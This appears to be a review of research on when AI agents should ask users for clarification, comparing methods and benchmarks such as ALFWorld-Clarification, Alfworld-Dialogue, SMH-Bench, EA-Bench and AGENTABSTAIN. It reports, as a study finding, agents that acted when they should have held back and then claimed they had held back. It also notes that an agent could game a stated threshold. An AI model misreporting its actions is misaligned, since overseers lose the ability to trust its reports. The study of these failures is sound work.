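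Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, had already argued that an agent with an ambiguous instruction should ask about it as well as report a numerical estimate of its uncertainty. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, which covers agents that use software tools, Suri, Mathur and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions.

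In Matsnev's method, the model writes the following at each step, in this order:

1. Its reasoning.
2. A number $u$ from 0 to 1 for how incomplete the instruction is, with an explanation.
3. A command.
4. A number $c$ from 0 to 1 for its confidence that the command will advance the task, with an explanation.

The prompt describes three points on the scale for $u$. At 0, the goal has exactly one correct solution. At 0.5, it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference. At 1, critical details are missing. The model may also write values in between. If $a$ is the command the model proposes and $\theta$ is a fixed threshold, the agent's actual move is

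$$a^* = \begin{cases} \text{request clarification} & \text{if } u \geq \theta, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The main tests use $\theta = 0.5$. Both numbers and both explanations stay in the history. The confidence score $c$ has no effect on whether the agent asks.

Matsnev compares this with two methods that use only the confidence score. ReAct+UE adds the score and its explanation to ReAct but leaves them out of the history. Uncertainty-Aware Memory (UAM), which Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, keeps them in the history so the agent can take its earlier uncertainty into account. Agents using either method can also request clarification, and their prompts advise them to do so if the goal is ambiguous or lacks key details, but they don't have to, whatever the score.

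A forced request may help because models often notice a problem without acting on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognised ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but overwhelmingly answered such questions directly in ordinary use.

However, Matsnev's prompt also differs from the other two in advising the model to be "meticulous" and to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. This advice could account for some of the improvement. Adding it to UAM, without the second score, would show how much.

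### Results for five models

| | F1: ReAct+UE | F1: UAM | F1: two scores | Success: ReAct+UE | Success: UAM | Success: two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.367 | 0.538 | 0.638 | 36.2% | 47.1% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.722 | 54.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.087 | 0.383 | 0.667 | 64.7% | 54.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.639 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 20.6% |
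| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.299 | 0.241 | 0.722 | 27.1% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| Average | 0.391 | 0.499 | 0.678 | 41.2% | 41.1% | 37.3% |

The average F1 with two scores is 73% higher than with ReAct+UE and 36% higher than with UAM. Only DeepSeek did better with a single score.

These gains look smaller next to an agent that asks in every episode. That agent makes every needed request, so its recall is 1. Half of its requests are needed, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is $1/1.5 \approx 0.667$. The two-score method's average of 0.678 is barely higher, and GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5 fall below 0.667. The gains also look smaller by this comparison on Matsnev's companion benchmark, an online shop where the shortened instructions omit details such as colour. The two-score method averages 0.455 there.

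F1 doesn't count correct decisions to proceed, which an agent that always asks never makes. Accuracy, the share of episodes in which the agent decided correctly, does include them. It is 50% for always asking, 58% for ReAct+UE, 63% for UAM and 68% for the two-score method. The second score seems to help agents tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, but the two-score method is about five percentage points more accurate than UAM.

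### GPT-5.1 asks too little and DeepSeek too much

GPT-5.1 had a precision of 0.938 and a recall of 0.484, so nearly all its requests for clarification were needed, but it missed more than half of the incomplete instructions. DeepSeek had a precision of 0.591 and a recall of 0.929, so it caught almost every incomplete instruction but also asked about many complete ones.

Matsnev gives these results as rates, but one can infer the episode counts from them. For GPT-5.1, $15/16 \approx 0.938$ and $15/31 \approx 0.484$, which means the model made 15 needed requests and 1 needless one, and missed 16. With 38 correct decisions to proceed, it was right in 53 of 70 episodes, or 75.7%, which matches the published accuracy. DeepSeek's counts can be inferred the same way.

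| Inferred number of episodes | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Needed requests | 15 | 39 |
| Needless requests | 1 | 27 |
| Missed requests | 16 | 3 |
| Correct decisions to proceed | 38 | 14 |
| Total | 70 | 83 |

The success rates also fit these totals, at 32 out of 70 for GPT-5.1 and 19 out of 83 for DeepSeek. But Matsnev ran each method on 100 tasks, so if the inference is right, the scores leave out 30 of GPT-5.1's episodes and 17 of DeepSeek's, and the two models were scored on different sets of tasks. If episodes were dropped because the agent ran into problems, the scores could also be misleadingly high.

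The missing episodes probably don't change the contrast between the two models. If exactly 50 of the 100 tasks were incomplete, GPT-5.1 is missing 19 of them, and its true recall could be between 30% (15/50) and 68% (34/50). DeepSeek is missing 8, so its recall would be higher in every case, between 78% and 94%. GPT-5.1 could lose its lead in precision only if it had asked needlessly in nearly all of its 11 missing complete tasks, and it did so in just 1 of the 39 that remain.

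Smaller differences are less certain. GPT-5.1's rates with UAM are consistent with 14 needed and 5 needless requests in 68 episodes. On these counts, the second score mainly reduced needless requests, and GPT-5.1 caught hardly any more of the incomplete instructions.

Which model's behaviour is better depends on the costs of the two errors. GPT-5.1 missed 52% of incomplete instructions and asked about 3% of complete ones. DeepSeek missed 7% and asked about 66%. Let $m$ be the cost of a missed request, $n$ the cost of a needless one, and $s$ the share of instructions that are incomplete. The two models do equally well when

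$$\frac{m}{n} \approx 1.4 \times \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

In this benchmark $s$ is one half, so DeepSeek's behaviour is better if a missed request is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a needless one. If only one instruction in ten were incomplete, a missed request would have to be about 13 times as bad. DeepSeek's precision would also fall to about 14%, even if it reacted to each kind of instruction as before.

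### The effect of the threshold

Matsnev also ran the two-score method with a lower threshold and a higher one.

| F1 at each threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.071 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.707 | 0.722 | 0.878 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.681 | 0.667 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.698 | 0.639 | 0.500 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.733 | 0.722 | 0.588 |
| Average | 0.711 | 0.678 | 0.499 |

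At 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking. Its recall of 0.037 is consistent with making 1 needed request and missing 26. DeepSeek improved sharply, and its rates are consistent with making 43 needed requests and 11 needless ones, and missing 1. GPT-5.1 seems to rarely rate even an incomplete instruction at 0.75, while DeepSeek seems to often rate complete ones at around 0.5.

DeepSeek's ratings may be a reasonable interpretation of the prompt. "Put a mug in a drawer" doesn't specify which mug or which drawer, so it has more than one correct solution. In ALFWorld any mug and any drawer will do, and the benchmark counts a request for clarification as unnecessary. But the model is told to imagine a real user, who might well care which mug and drawer it chooses.

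Choosing the best threshold for each model would raise the average F1 to about 0.745. That figure is probably too high, because the thresholds are chosen and tested on the same tasks.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, since each column comes from a separate set of runs. If the ratings stayed the same, a higher threshold could only reduce the number of requests, yet DeepSeek's recall rose from 0.929 to 0.977 between 0.5 and 0.75. The prompt also states the threshold, so a model could avoid asking by giving a rating just below it. Hiding the threshold from the model would prevent this.

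The difference in results between the 0.25 and 0.5 thresholds is especially hard to interpret. A model that used only the three values described in the prompt would ask in the same cases at both. The averages differ by just 0.03, which could easily be chance variation between runs.

### The cost of added self-assessment

Averaged over all five models and five benchmarks, the success rate was 28.6% with ReAct+UE, 27.8% with UAM and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev calls this decline "capability dilution". In episodes where the two-score agent failed and ReAct+UE succeeded, the agent often wrote at length about whether the goal was complete and then gave little thought to its next command.

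Across the five models, the average success rate in plain ALFWorld fell from 60.6% with ReAct+UE to 56.5% with UAM and 56.0% with two scores. Most of the loss therefore appeared when the agents began keeping their confidence scores in the history, before they had to rate the instruction. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues had found a slight gain from the same change, from 63.6% to 65.7%, which is about three games out of 140. Matsnev describes ALFWorld as largely spared, but this is true only of GPT-5.1, whose success rate was 57.5% with ReAct+UE, 68.5% with UAM and 58.9% with two scores.

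Most of the overall decline also comes from one of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. DeepSeek's success rate in ALFWorld-Clarification fell from 54.0% with ReAct+UE to 22.9% with two scores, which accounts for about 1.2 of the 1.6 points lost. Without this result, the two-score method would have a slightly higher average than UAM.

The longer prompt alone probably didn't cause this collapse, because DeepSeek's success rate in plain ALFWorld fell only from 72.9% to 70.9%. Repeated requests may have caused it. If DeepSeek rates a complete instruction at 0.5, the rule makes it ask. It learns nothing new, so it may give the same rating at the next step and have to ask again, using up the episode. Consistent with this, its success rate rose from 13.8% to 22.9% to 34.8% as the threshold went up, while the inferred number of needless requests fell from 33 to 27 to 11. Counting the requests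 in each episode would show whether DeepSeek was repeatedly asking.

The confidence scores are also far too high. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the method and benchmark. With ReAct+UE in ALFWorld-Clarification, it was 54 points. Since the agent succeeded 36% of the time, its final confidence must have averaged about 90%. An agent this confident would seldom ask if it asked only when its confidence was low. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues report similar overconfidence in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where some agents predicted 77% success and achieved 22%.

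Overconfident scores can still be useful if they are lower in episodes that fail. In plain ALFWorld, combining GPT-5.1's scores from every step by multiplication seemed to separate failures from successes very well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two-score method reached 0.90. But when Matsnev replaced the scores with random numbers, the result was 0.94. Failed episodes last longer, and multiplying more numbers between 0 and 1 gives a smaller product whatever they mean. (Matsnev defines the combined score as a geometric mean, which largely corrects for length. Random numbers combined that way would score close to 0.5, so the published figures probably come from the plain product.)

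### Carrying on without a goal

Agents may be less likely to notice a missing goal in the middle of a task. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 150 situations from partway through ALFWorld episodes and replaced the goal with "xxxx". Each model could act or ask the user a question, and gave ten responses to each situation. GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model than those Matsnev tested, acted in 81.3% of its responses and asked in the rest.

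Whether GPT-5.6-Sol acted depended on what it had just been doing. In 104 of the situations, the recent steps suggested an obvious next command, even though the history contained no usable goal. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe would naturally open the safe. The model acted in 99.7% of its responses in these situations. In 35 others, it still had to choose an object or a destination, and it acted in only 28.9% of its responses.

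Some models acted even while writing that the goal was missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged this in 91.9% of the responses in which it acted. GPT-5.4, which Liu and colleagues used as a judge, classified 89.9% of those actions as dependent on the missing details. A forced request should prevent ungrounded actions like these, where the agent has noticed the gap. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the gap in only 2.7% of the responses in which it acted, but its written reasoning was also much shorter.

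Acting on an incomplete instruction without asking can be the right choice. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues ran whole ALFWorld episodes with goals cut down to keywords, such as "kettle shelf" for "put a kettle in the shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked and completed 90.0% of tasks, compared with 94.7% with the full goal. The keywords often contained everything it needed. Qwen3-32B obtained the full goal by asking in 31.3% of its episodes and completed 68.0% of tasks, compared with 58.0% when it couldn't ask.

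### A request without a question

In ALFWorld-Clarification, the agent asks for clarification with a fixed command instead of writing its own question. If the instruction was incomplete, the command returns the whole goal, so an agent that mistakes a missing destination for a missing object still learns the destination. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the agent knows what to ask, which matters when it must choose between several visible objects, as in Ambiguous ALFWorld.

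In the keyword experiment, Liu and colleagues did have their agents write questions. GPT-5.4 revealed the full goal only if the question concerned a missing part of it, and gave an empty reply to questions about an object's location. Because one relevant question revealed the whole goal, this test also gave no extra credit for asking precisely.

The shortened goals may also be easier to spot than real omissions. If they all resemble Matsnev's two examples, a program could get a perfect F1 by searching for the words "something" and "somewhere". People often leave out details without any such sign. Matsnev suggests that future work use naturally ambiguous tasks and judge the questions themselves.

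The existing runs already contain some evidence about what the agents understood, because the model explains each of its ratings. When the model asked for clarification it needed, a researcher could compare its explanation with the part of the task that Matsnev removed. If the destination was missing but the model wrote that it didn't know which mug to use, it was right to ask but had misidentified what was missing.

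## Learning when to ask by practice: Alfworld-Dialogue

In ALFWorld-Clarification, an agent gets the whole goal as soon as it requests clarification, but in Alfworld-Dialogue it has to write its own questions and learns only what it asks about. Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues built Alfworld-Dialogue for *ZeroHero*, a study of how small a language-model agent can be when it trains for one environment at a time. Their agents have 5 to 50 million parameters. The largest has a thirtieth as many as the very small Qwen2.5 model that Dupty and colleagues trained. The agents start with random parameters and are not trained on ordinary text, so they learn to ask only from records of a larger model's games and from their own practice.

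### Requests with up to three missing parts

Alfworld-Dialogue keeps ALFWorld's six task types and its rules for completing them. Each request names the type of object but omits the destination, or the treatment (heating, cooling or cleaning) and quantity, or all three. For example, if the full task is to heat a mug and put it on the coffee table, the agent might learn where the mug has to go but not that it has to be hot or that one mug is enough.

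At each turn, the agent either picks a physical action from a list of valid ones or writes a question in its own words. It can ask up to eight questions. The language model Qwen3-4B answers them from a private list of facts about the task and the room. It is instructed to answer every part of the question and reveal nothing else, so an agent that asks only where to put the mug won't be told that the mug must also be heated.

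The private list covers several points that caused earlier agents to fail. One is that any object of the right type will do, which would have helped the agent that wanted to buy eggs because the only ones were in the garbage can. Another is that the agent must hold an object to heat it, the rule that Sonnet's checker got wrong. The list also includes each object's current location, including whether the agent is carrying it, so the answers can stay accurate when the agent moves something.

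Every request is incomplete, so the agent never has to decide whether to ask, which was the main difficulty in ALFWorld-Clarification. A fixed script could open every episode by asking for the destination, the treatment and the quantity. Two of those questions would be redundant when only the destination is missing, and the destination question would be redundant when the treatment and quantity are missing. The agent can avoid the redundant destination question by learning that a request with a destination always lacks the other two parts. But this shortcut depends on how the researchers shortened the tasks, and it would fail with people who often give complete instructions.

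### What the agent can still read

Before each decision, the agent's prompt contains the request, the latest observation, every earlier question and answer, and up to six recent physical actions with their results. It also lists the valid commands and the number of questions left. The agent writes no reasoning in this environment, so it can't leave notes for later decisions.

Suppose the agent sees a mug on a desk after its third physical action. It can still read that observation when it chooses its ninth physical action, but not when it chooses its tenth. Asking questions doesn't shorten this period, because the prompt lists them separately. The table shows what has happened to different facts ten physical actions after the agent learned them.

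| Fact | Still in the prompt? | Can the answerer supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Destination, treatment or quantity, from an answer | Yes | Yes |
| An object's location, from an answer | Yes, even if the object has since moved | Yes |
| An object's location, seen by the agent | No | Yes |
| Which drawers the agent has searched | No | No |
| That the agent has heated the mug | No | No |
| That the agent has delivered the first of two pencils | No | Only through that pencil's location |

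The private list has an entry for the number of objects still to deliver, but it reads "unknown" until the whole task is complete, so an agent that asked how many pencils were left would learn nothing. If the agent instead asked where pencil 1 was, the answerer could reply that it was in the drawer, and the agent could infer that it had already delivered that pencil.

The agent can avoid most redundant questions here. The request and all the answers stay in the prompt, so it never needs to ask for the destination twice, or to ask for one that the request states. It also doesn't need to ask about an object it saw within its last six physical actions. If it saw the object earlier than that, the question is still redundant, but the agent, like the trained agents that see only their last two moves, can't know this. Asking may then be the best choice, since the alternative is to search again.

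An agent with questions to spare could also use them to preserve facts that would otherwise disappear from its prompt. If it sees a mug that it will need later and asks where the mug is, the question is redundant, but the answer stays in the prompt for the rest of the episode.

However, these permanent answers can mislead the agent. Suppose the answerer tells it that pencil 1 is on the desk. The agent puts pencil 1 in the drawer, then spends seven physical actions looking for a second pencil. By then the prompt no longer shows that the agent moved pencil 1, but it still contains the old answer, so the agent may go back to the desk for it. Asking about pencil 1 again would not be redundant, because its location has changed.

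The small agents copy games played by a larger model, Gemma-4-26B, which gets the same prompt with extra instructions. It is told to "never ask again for information already given" and that earlier answers "remain valid". Answers about the destination, treatment and quantity do remain valid, but an answer about an object's location is wrong once the agent has moved the object. Because the small agents don't get these instructions, they can learn not to repeat questions only from the larger model's example or from practice.

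### Copying an expert, then practising

Sorokin and colleagues collected successful episodes from the larger model, which they call the expert, and trained each small agent to predict the expert's next command or question. The expert wrote brief reasoning before each move, but in this environment the researchers didn't train the small agents to reproduce it. The agents could learn when the expert asked about the treatment, but had to work out why from the prompt. Keeping only successful episodes doesn't remove redundant questions, because an episode can contain several and still succeed.

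The last column of the table gives the number of games that each success rate implies.

| Agent | Success rate, test games | Games out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million parameters, imitation only | 51.5% | 69 |
| 10 million parameters, imitation only | 67.2% | 90 |
| 50 million parameters, imitation only | 41.0% | 55 |
| Expert | 67.9% | 91 |
| 5 million parameters, after reinforcement learning | 74.4% | About 100 |

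The agent with 10 million parameters completed just one game fewer than the expert it had copied. The largest agent did worst, perhaps because it memorised the limited set of recorded games.

The researchers did the reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the agent can change in one update. The 74.4% is an average over three runs that began from a different 5-million-parameter agent. That agent had learned from 32,578 expert moves, so practice did not necessarily add the 23 points between the first and last rows. The lead over the expert is also uncertain, because an agent with a true success rate of 68% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 76% on 134 games.

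The researchers also tried adding the expert's supervision of the agent's language during reinforcement learning. With it, the agent solved 83.3% of the validation tasks, a separate set used during development, compared with 93.3% without it. In an online shop, the same addition raised the success rate from 50.0% to 67.2%. The household agent may have already become better than the expert and been held back by imitating its language. But the difference was only six tasks out of 60, which could be chance.

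### Succeeding without the right question

A higher success rate doesn't show that the agent learned to ask better questions. With practice, it may have improved by searching more efficiently, using the microwave correctly or avoiding invalid commands. Sorokin and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent's questions sought the information missing from the request, and they describe this as an open question. They also didn't report how many questions it asked.

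An agent can succeed without asking for a missing part of the instruction. The test games appear to be ALFWorld's standard 134, of which only 17 require two objects. An agent that always assumes one object is enough would be right in 87% of the games. In the others, it could notice that the episode hadn't ended and deliver a second object. Similarly, if the instruction doesn't say to heat a mug, the agent could deliver it unheated, then heat it and deliver it again. These actions would be ungrounded, but the episodes would count as successes.

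Practice has also damaged an agent's language in the survival game Crafter. After training with PPO alone, the agent repeated the marker that introduces its action in 72% of its responses to a fixed set of prompts, which it never did before training. Repeated markers would be invalid in Alfworld-Dialogue, but no similar rule would prevent clumsy questions that the answerer could still understand.

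A program could check the questions fairly easily, since the researchers know which parts each request omits. In *Asking for Knowledge*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) did a similar check on agents that could query a source of facts in simple grid worlds. They defined precision as the number of different useful questions divided by all questions, including repeats. If an agent needs three facts, asks for each once and then repeats two of the questions, its recall is 100% but its precision is 60%. In Alfworld-Dialogue, the program would need to treat questions about locations separately, because they can spare the agent a search even though the location was never part of the request.

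Running the fixed script and then asking where the object is would also be a useful control here, as asking a fixed question would be in plain ALFWorld.

### Rewards without a price on questions

The limits on an episode give the agent little reason to ask sparingly. It has 60 decisions, which can include at most 50 physical actions and eight questions, so it can use all of both and still have two decisions left for invalid output. The expert's instructions mention that questions have a cost, but Sorokin and colleagues give no reward formula and describe no penalty for questions in the small agent's training.

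Without a penalty for asking, training does little to discourage repeated questions. Suppose that asking for the destination raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%, so training strongly encourages the agent to ask. Asking again leaves the chance at 70%, so training has no consistent effect on the repeat, and an agent that copied the habit of repeating questions from the expert could keep it however long it practices. If success is worth 1, even a penalty of 0.01 per question would gradually discourage the repeat. Discounting later rewards would have a similar effect because each question delays success.

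The penalty for asking can also be too high. At 0.05, the agent would learn not to ask for a location if knowing it raised the chance of success by only three percentage points.

Gao and colleagues used that penalty for each question in DialFRED. In a further test, they cut it to 0.002, cut the penalty for a question the answerer couldn't answer from 0.1 to 0.01, and let the agent ask after every step instead of every five. The number of questions per task rose from 0.71 to 21.39, while the success rate in unseen rooms rose only from 33.6% to 34.7%. The agent had five times as many chances to ask but asked about 30 times as many questions, so the smaller penalties probably account for much of the increase beyond fivefold.

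*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) reports a similar effect in web agents that ask users about their preferences. Removing the penalty for asking from the rule that selects questions led the agents to ask 1.79 times as many. This version did worse than the original when the evaluation applied the same penalty per question to both.

Rewarding only success can also have the opposite result, an agent that never learns to ask. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated robot to fetch a particular object, such as one of several cups, when the request didn't say which. With a reward for success and a small penalty for each step, the robot asked no questions and never succeeded. Like Shridhar and colleagues' early agent, it had no reward to learn from without a success.

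The robot did much better when the researchers also rewarded it for completing subgoals and asking useful questions, and penalised it for exceeding the minimum number of questions needed. It then succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in unseen scenes, although it still asked 2.6 times the minimum. Robots that could ask more questions without a penalty succeeded more often but asked more than they needed to.

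Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found the same trade-off in questions about financial tables. They started with a model that never asked for clarification. After training on the quality of its final answers alone, it asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries. With extra rewards for asking at the right time and for asking informative questions, it asked about 87.3% of them, but it also asked about more of the clear queries, up from 3.5% to 26.0%.

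Another option is to reward the agent for each new piece of relevant information, as Liu, Yuan and colleagues did. Without this bonus and the other parts of their method, their agent learned not to ask anything. The agent gets no bonus for hearing the same answer twice, so the bonus doesn't encourage it to repeat questions. However, the researchers suspect that in a text-based kitchen, the agent asked unnecessary new questions to collect more of the bonus.

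The small agents in Alfworld-Dialogue are less likely to stop asking, because they begin by copying an expert that asks, and many tasks are hard to complete without the missing destination. They are more likely to ask more questions than they need, which the success rate doesn't measure. *Ask When It Pays* (2026), which tests agents that search a home for a particular object, accounts for questions by multiplying the credit for each success by $e^{-\sum_k w_k n_k}$, where $n_k$ is the number of questions of type $k$ and $w_k$ is the penalty for each one. It counts repeated questions every time. If every question had a penalty of 0.1, a success with three questions would score 0.74 and a success with eight would score 0.45.

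## Counting needless questions: SMH-Bench and EA-Bench

A fixed penalty for each question is the same whether the question is useful or needless. Telling the two apart requires comparing each question with what the agent already knew. Two benchmarks from 2026 are designed to make this comparison, one in simulated smart homes and the other in office work and errands.

### A judge for clarification questions

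In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a language model controls lights, air conditioners, ovens and other devices in a simulated home. The homes range from small apartments to a house with 31 rooms and 135 devices. The 1,100 tasks include direct commands, scheduled routines, factual questions about the home and 150 ambiguous requests. Some of the ambiguous requests are complaints, such as "The room is too dark." Others omit a detail, such as how long the oven should heat the user's lunch.

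The researchers tested 13 models in two settings. In the direct setting, the model reads the complete state of the home before it answers. In the interactive setting, it starts with lists of rooms and devices and has to look up the rest with tools.

When the model asks for clarification, GPT-5 judges whether the question was reasonable and necessary, given the request, a summary of the home and the conversation so far. GPT-5 is instructed to reject questions that repeat something explicit in the conversation or the summary, are irrelevant or very broad, or concern a request that was already clear.

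This standard is stricter than a ban on redundant questions. In the interactive setting, an agent might ask whether the bedroom lamp is on without having checked. The question isn't redundant as defined here, because the agent hasn't observed the answer, but the judge can reject it if the summary gives the lamp's state. That is sensible when checking takes one tool call, but the same rule would penalize useful questions if the agent had to search nine closed cupboards for the answer.

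The researchers compared the judge, GPT-5, with human experts on 200 random items, and the two agreed on 98%. GPT-5 also judges answers to factual queries, and the researchers report no separate agreement figure for clarification questions. Deciding whether a question was necessary is probably harder than checking how many lamps are on, so agreement on clarification questions may be below 98%.

The table shows results for the four models whose errors the researchers sorted by type. The last two columns count errors across all tasks in the direct setting.

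| Model | Success on ambiguous requests, direct | Success on ambiguous requests, interactive | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% | 85 | 26 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to ask a needed question more than three times as often as it asked a needless one, while DeepSeek did the reverse. Twelve of the 13 models handled ambiguous requests better in the interactive setting.

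The success rates cover the whole task, so an agent can ask a good question and still fail. In one case, after the user explained how to prepare a reception room for guests, the agent used six tool calls to inspect individual lights and reached its ten-call limit before it got to the air conditioning or the music.

The column for needless questions counts every case in which the model asked and the benchmark expected it to act. This includes cases where the model was choosing between two plausible devices, so not every question counted is redundant. The judge writes a one-sentence reason for each verdict, and the researchers could use these reasons to sort the rejected questions and count the redundant ones.

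### Facts requested and facts required

In *EA-Bench*, Wan, Xu and Zhao (2026) count facts instead of questions. They adapted 63 tasks, such as ordering gifts, rescheduling meetings and reconciling accounts, and wrote 169 variants with missing, conflicting or superfluous information. The agent works with files and software tools and can question a simulated user, played by GPT-5.5, who knows a fixed set of facts.

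Let $R_t$ be the set of facts that the agent requests from the user at step $t$, and $|R_t|$ the number of facts in it. The total number requested is

$$Q = \sum_t |R_t|.$$

A fact that the agent requests twice in one message counts once, but a fact it requests in two separate messages counts twice. Let $I^{\text{ref}}$ be the smallest number of facts from the user that settles what the correct result is. The excess is

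$$E_i = Q - I^{\text{ref}}.$$

To find $I^{\text{ref}}$, the researchers vary the missing facts and check which changes alter the required result. $I^{\text{ref}}$ can be smaller than the number of missing facts. For example, if a person says they don't want tea, the agent no longer needs to know which cup to use.

In one published example, Kimi K3 has to send gifts to several people, including Grant. The task file states that "Grant's confirmed destination for this purchase is G ADDR2." Nothing is missing from this version of the task, so $I^{\text{ref}} = 0$. Kimi still asks the user which address is Grant's confirmed home address, which makes $Q = 1$ and $E_i = +1$. Kimi completes the task correctly, so its success rate doesn't reflect the needless question. In another example, the model HY4 requests four facts when two are enough, because it asks the user to confirm policies it already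 has.

Wan and colleagues measure tool calls in a similar way. If $A$ is the number of calls the agent made, including questions, and $K$ is the number of operations the task requires, the excess is

$$E_t = A - \left(K + \mathbb{1}[I^{\text{ref}} > 0]\right).$$

The last term allows the agent one call to ask questions if it needs anything from the user, since it can ask for everything in a single message. An agent that requests two necessary facts in two messages therefore has no excess facts but one excess call.

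They also separate grounded successes, in which the agent obtained the facts it needed, from successes that relied on an unsupported assumption. On the easier tasks, 22.7% of successes with imperfect information were ungrounded. In some of these, the agent had failed to ask the user, and in others it had not read all the relevant files.

The next table covers the easier tasks. The second column gives the average number of facts requested when the instructions were complete. The other columns cover 23 variants at the lowest level of missing information, each of which seems to lack one fact. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

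| Model | Facts requested, nothing missing | Facts requested, one missing | Passed, of 23 | Passed with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 0.2 | 1.0 | 19 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 18 | 12 |
| HY4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 18 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.0 | 0.5 | 18 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.0 | 0.4 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.2 | 12 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12 | 8 |

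The ninth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, requested 0.5 facts on average when one was missing and passed 10 variants.

Astra, an OpenAI model, usually asked when it needed to, and all its successes were grounded. It was also the only model with a nonzero figure for needless requests in the second column, since Kimi's figure, which includes its question about Grant, rounds to zero. The other models tended to leave out questions they needed to ask, and more than half of Seed 2.1 Pro's successes were ungrounded. Missed questions were therefore much more common than needless ones in this test. In failed attempts on the easier tasks, every model also made fewer requests, on average, than the task required.

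The harder tasks give little evidence about needless questions, because the agents hardly asked any questions at all. Wan and colleagues also had no validated minimum number of questions for those tasks, so they couldn't calculate the excess.

An average of $E_i$ can hide both kinds of error, because a needless request adds one and a missed request subtracts one, so Wan and colleagues plot the positive and negative gaps separately. But the errors can also cancel within a single task. Suppose an agent asks for Grant's address, which it already has, and doesn't ask which payment card to use, which it needs to know. Then $Q = 1$, $I^{\text{ref}} = 1$ and $E_i = 0$. To detect this, a program has to compare the facts the agent requested with the facts it needed, as well as the number of each.

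### Pairs that differ in one detail

Another way to test whether an agent asks for the right reason is to change one detail and see whether its behaviour changes too. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks that agents carry out with software tools. The agent should act on one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, for instance because a detail is missing or two records conflict. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

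An agent that always acts scores zero on this measure, and so does one that always asks. This improves on F1, under which always asking scores about 0.667 in ALFWorld-Clarification. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability $p$ passes a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most one quarter.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should act, compared with 76.5% for Opus, but held back correctly in 65.4% of the others, compared with 79.0% for Opus. Passing one version of a pair did not make a model more likely to pass the other.

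In some tasks, the problem came to light only while the agent was working. In 74% of the cases where the agent failed to hold back in these tasks, a tool had already returned evidence of the problem. The household agent that overlooked two pens in its history likewise failed to use information it already had.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues check the agent's actions as well as its final message. In 115 runs, about 2.6% of those where it should have held back, the agent acted anyway and then claimed that it had held back. A judge given only the final message would have passed all 115, but the check on actions caught 98 of them.

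The benchmark gives equal credit for refusing and asking, and it doesn't count repeated questions, but its paired design would be easy to adapt to households. A researcher could write two histories that are identical except that in one the agent has seen scissors in drawer 2. When asked to fetch the scissors, the agent should go straight to the drawer if it has seen them there, and otherwise search or ask. To pass both cases, it would have to use its history.

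### What a question costs the person

These benchmarks show which questions were unnecessary but not how much harm those questions did. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the cost of asking into $\kappa$ for interrupting the person, $\eta$ for the time needed to answer, and $w$ for each period the task remains unfinished. The person is available in each period with probability $a$, so the agent waits $1/a$ periods on average for an answer. The agent can also search for the information itself, at a cost of $c$ per attempt.

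Suppose an agent has asked its question and has nothing else to do. If its next search would succeed with probability $q$, it should search while the person is unavailable whenever

$$q\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

A successful search saves the person the trouble of answering and the agent the expected wait. In one example, $w = \eta = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$. There is a 60% chance that the information is there, and if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search succeeds with probability 0.3 and has an expected benefit of $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$, far above the penalty $c$ for searching. After five failures, the next search has a probability of success of about 0.02 and an expected benefit of about 0.07, which is less than $c$, so the agent should stop.

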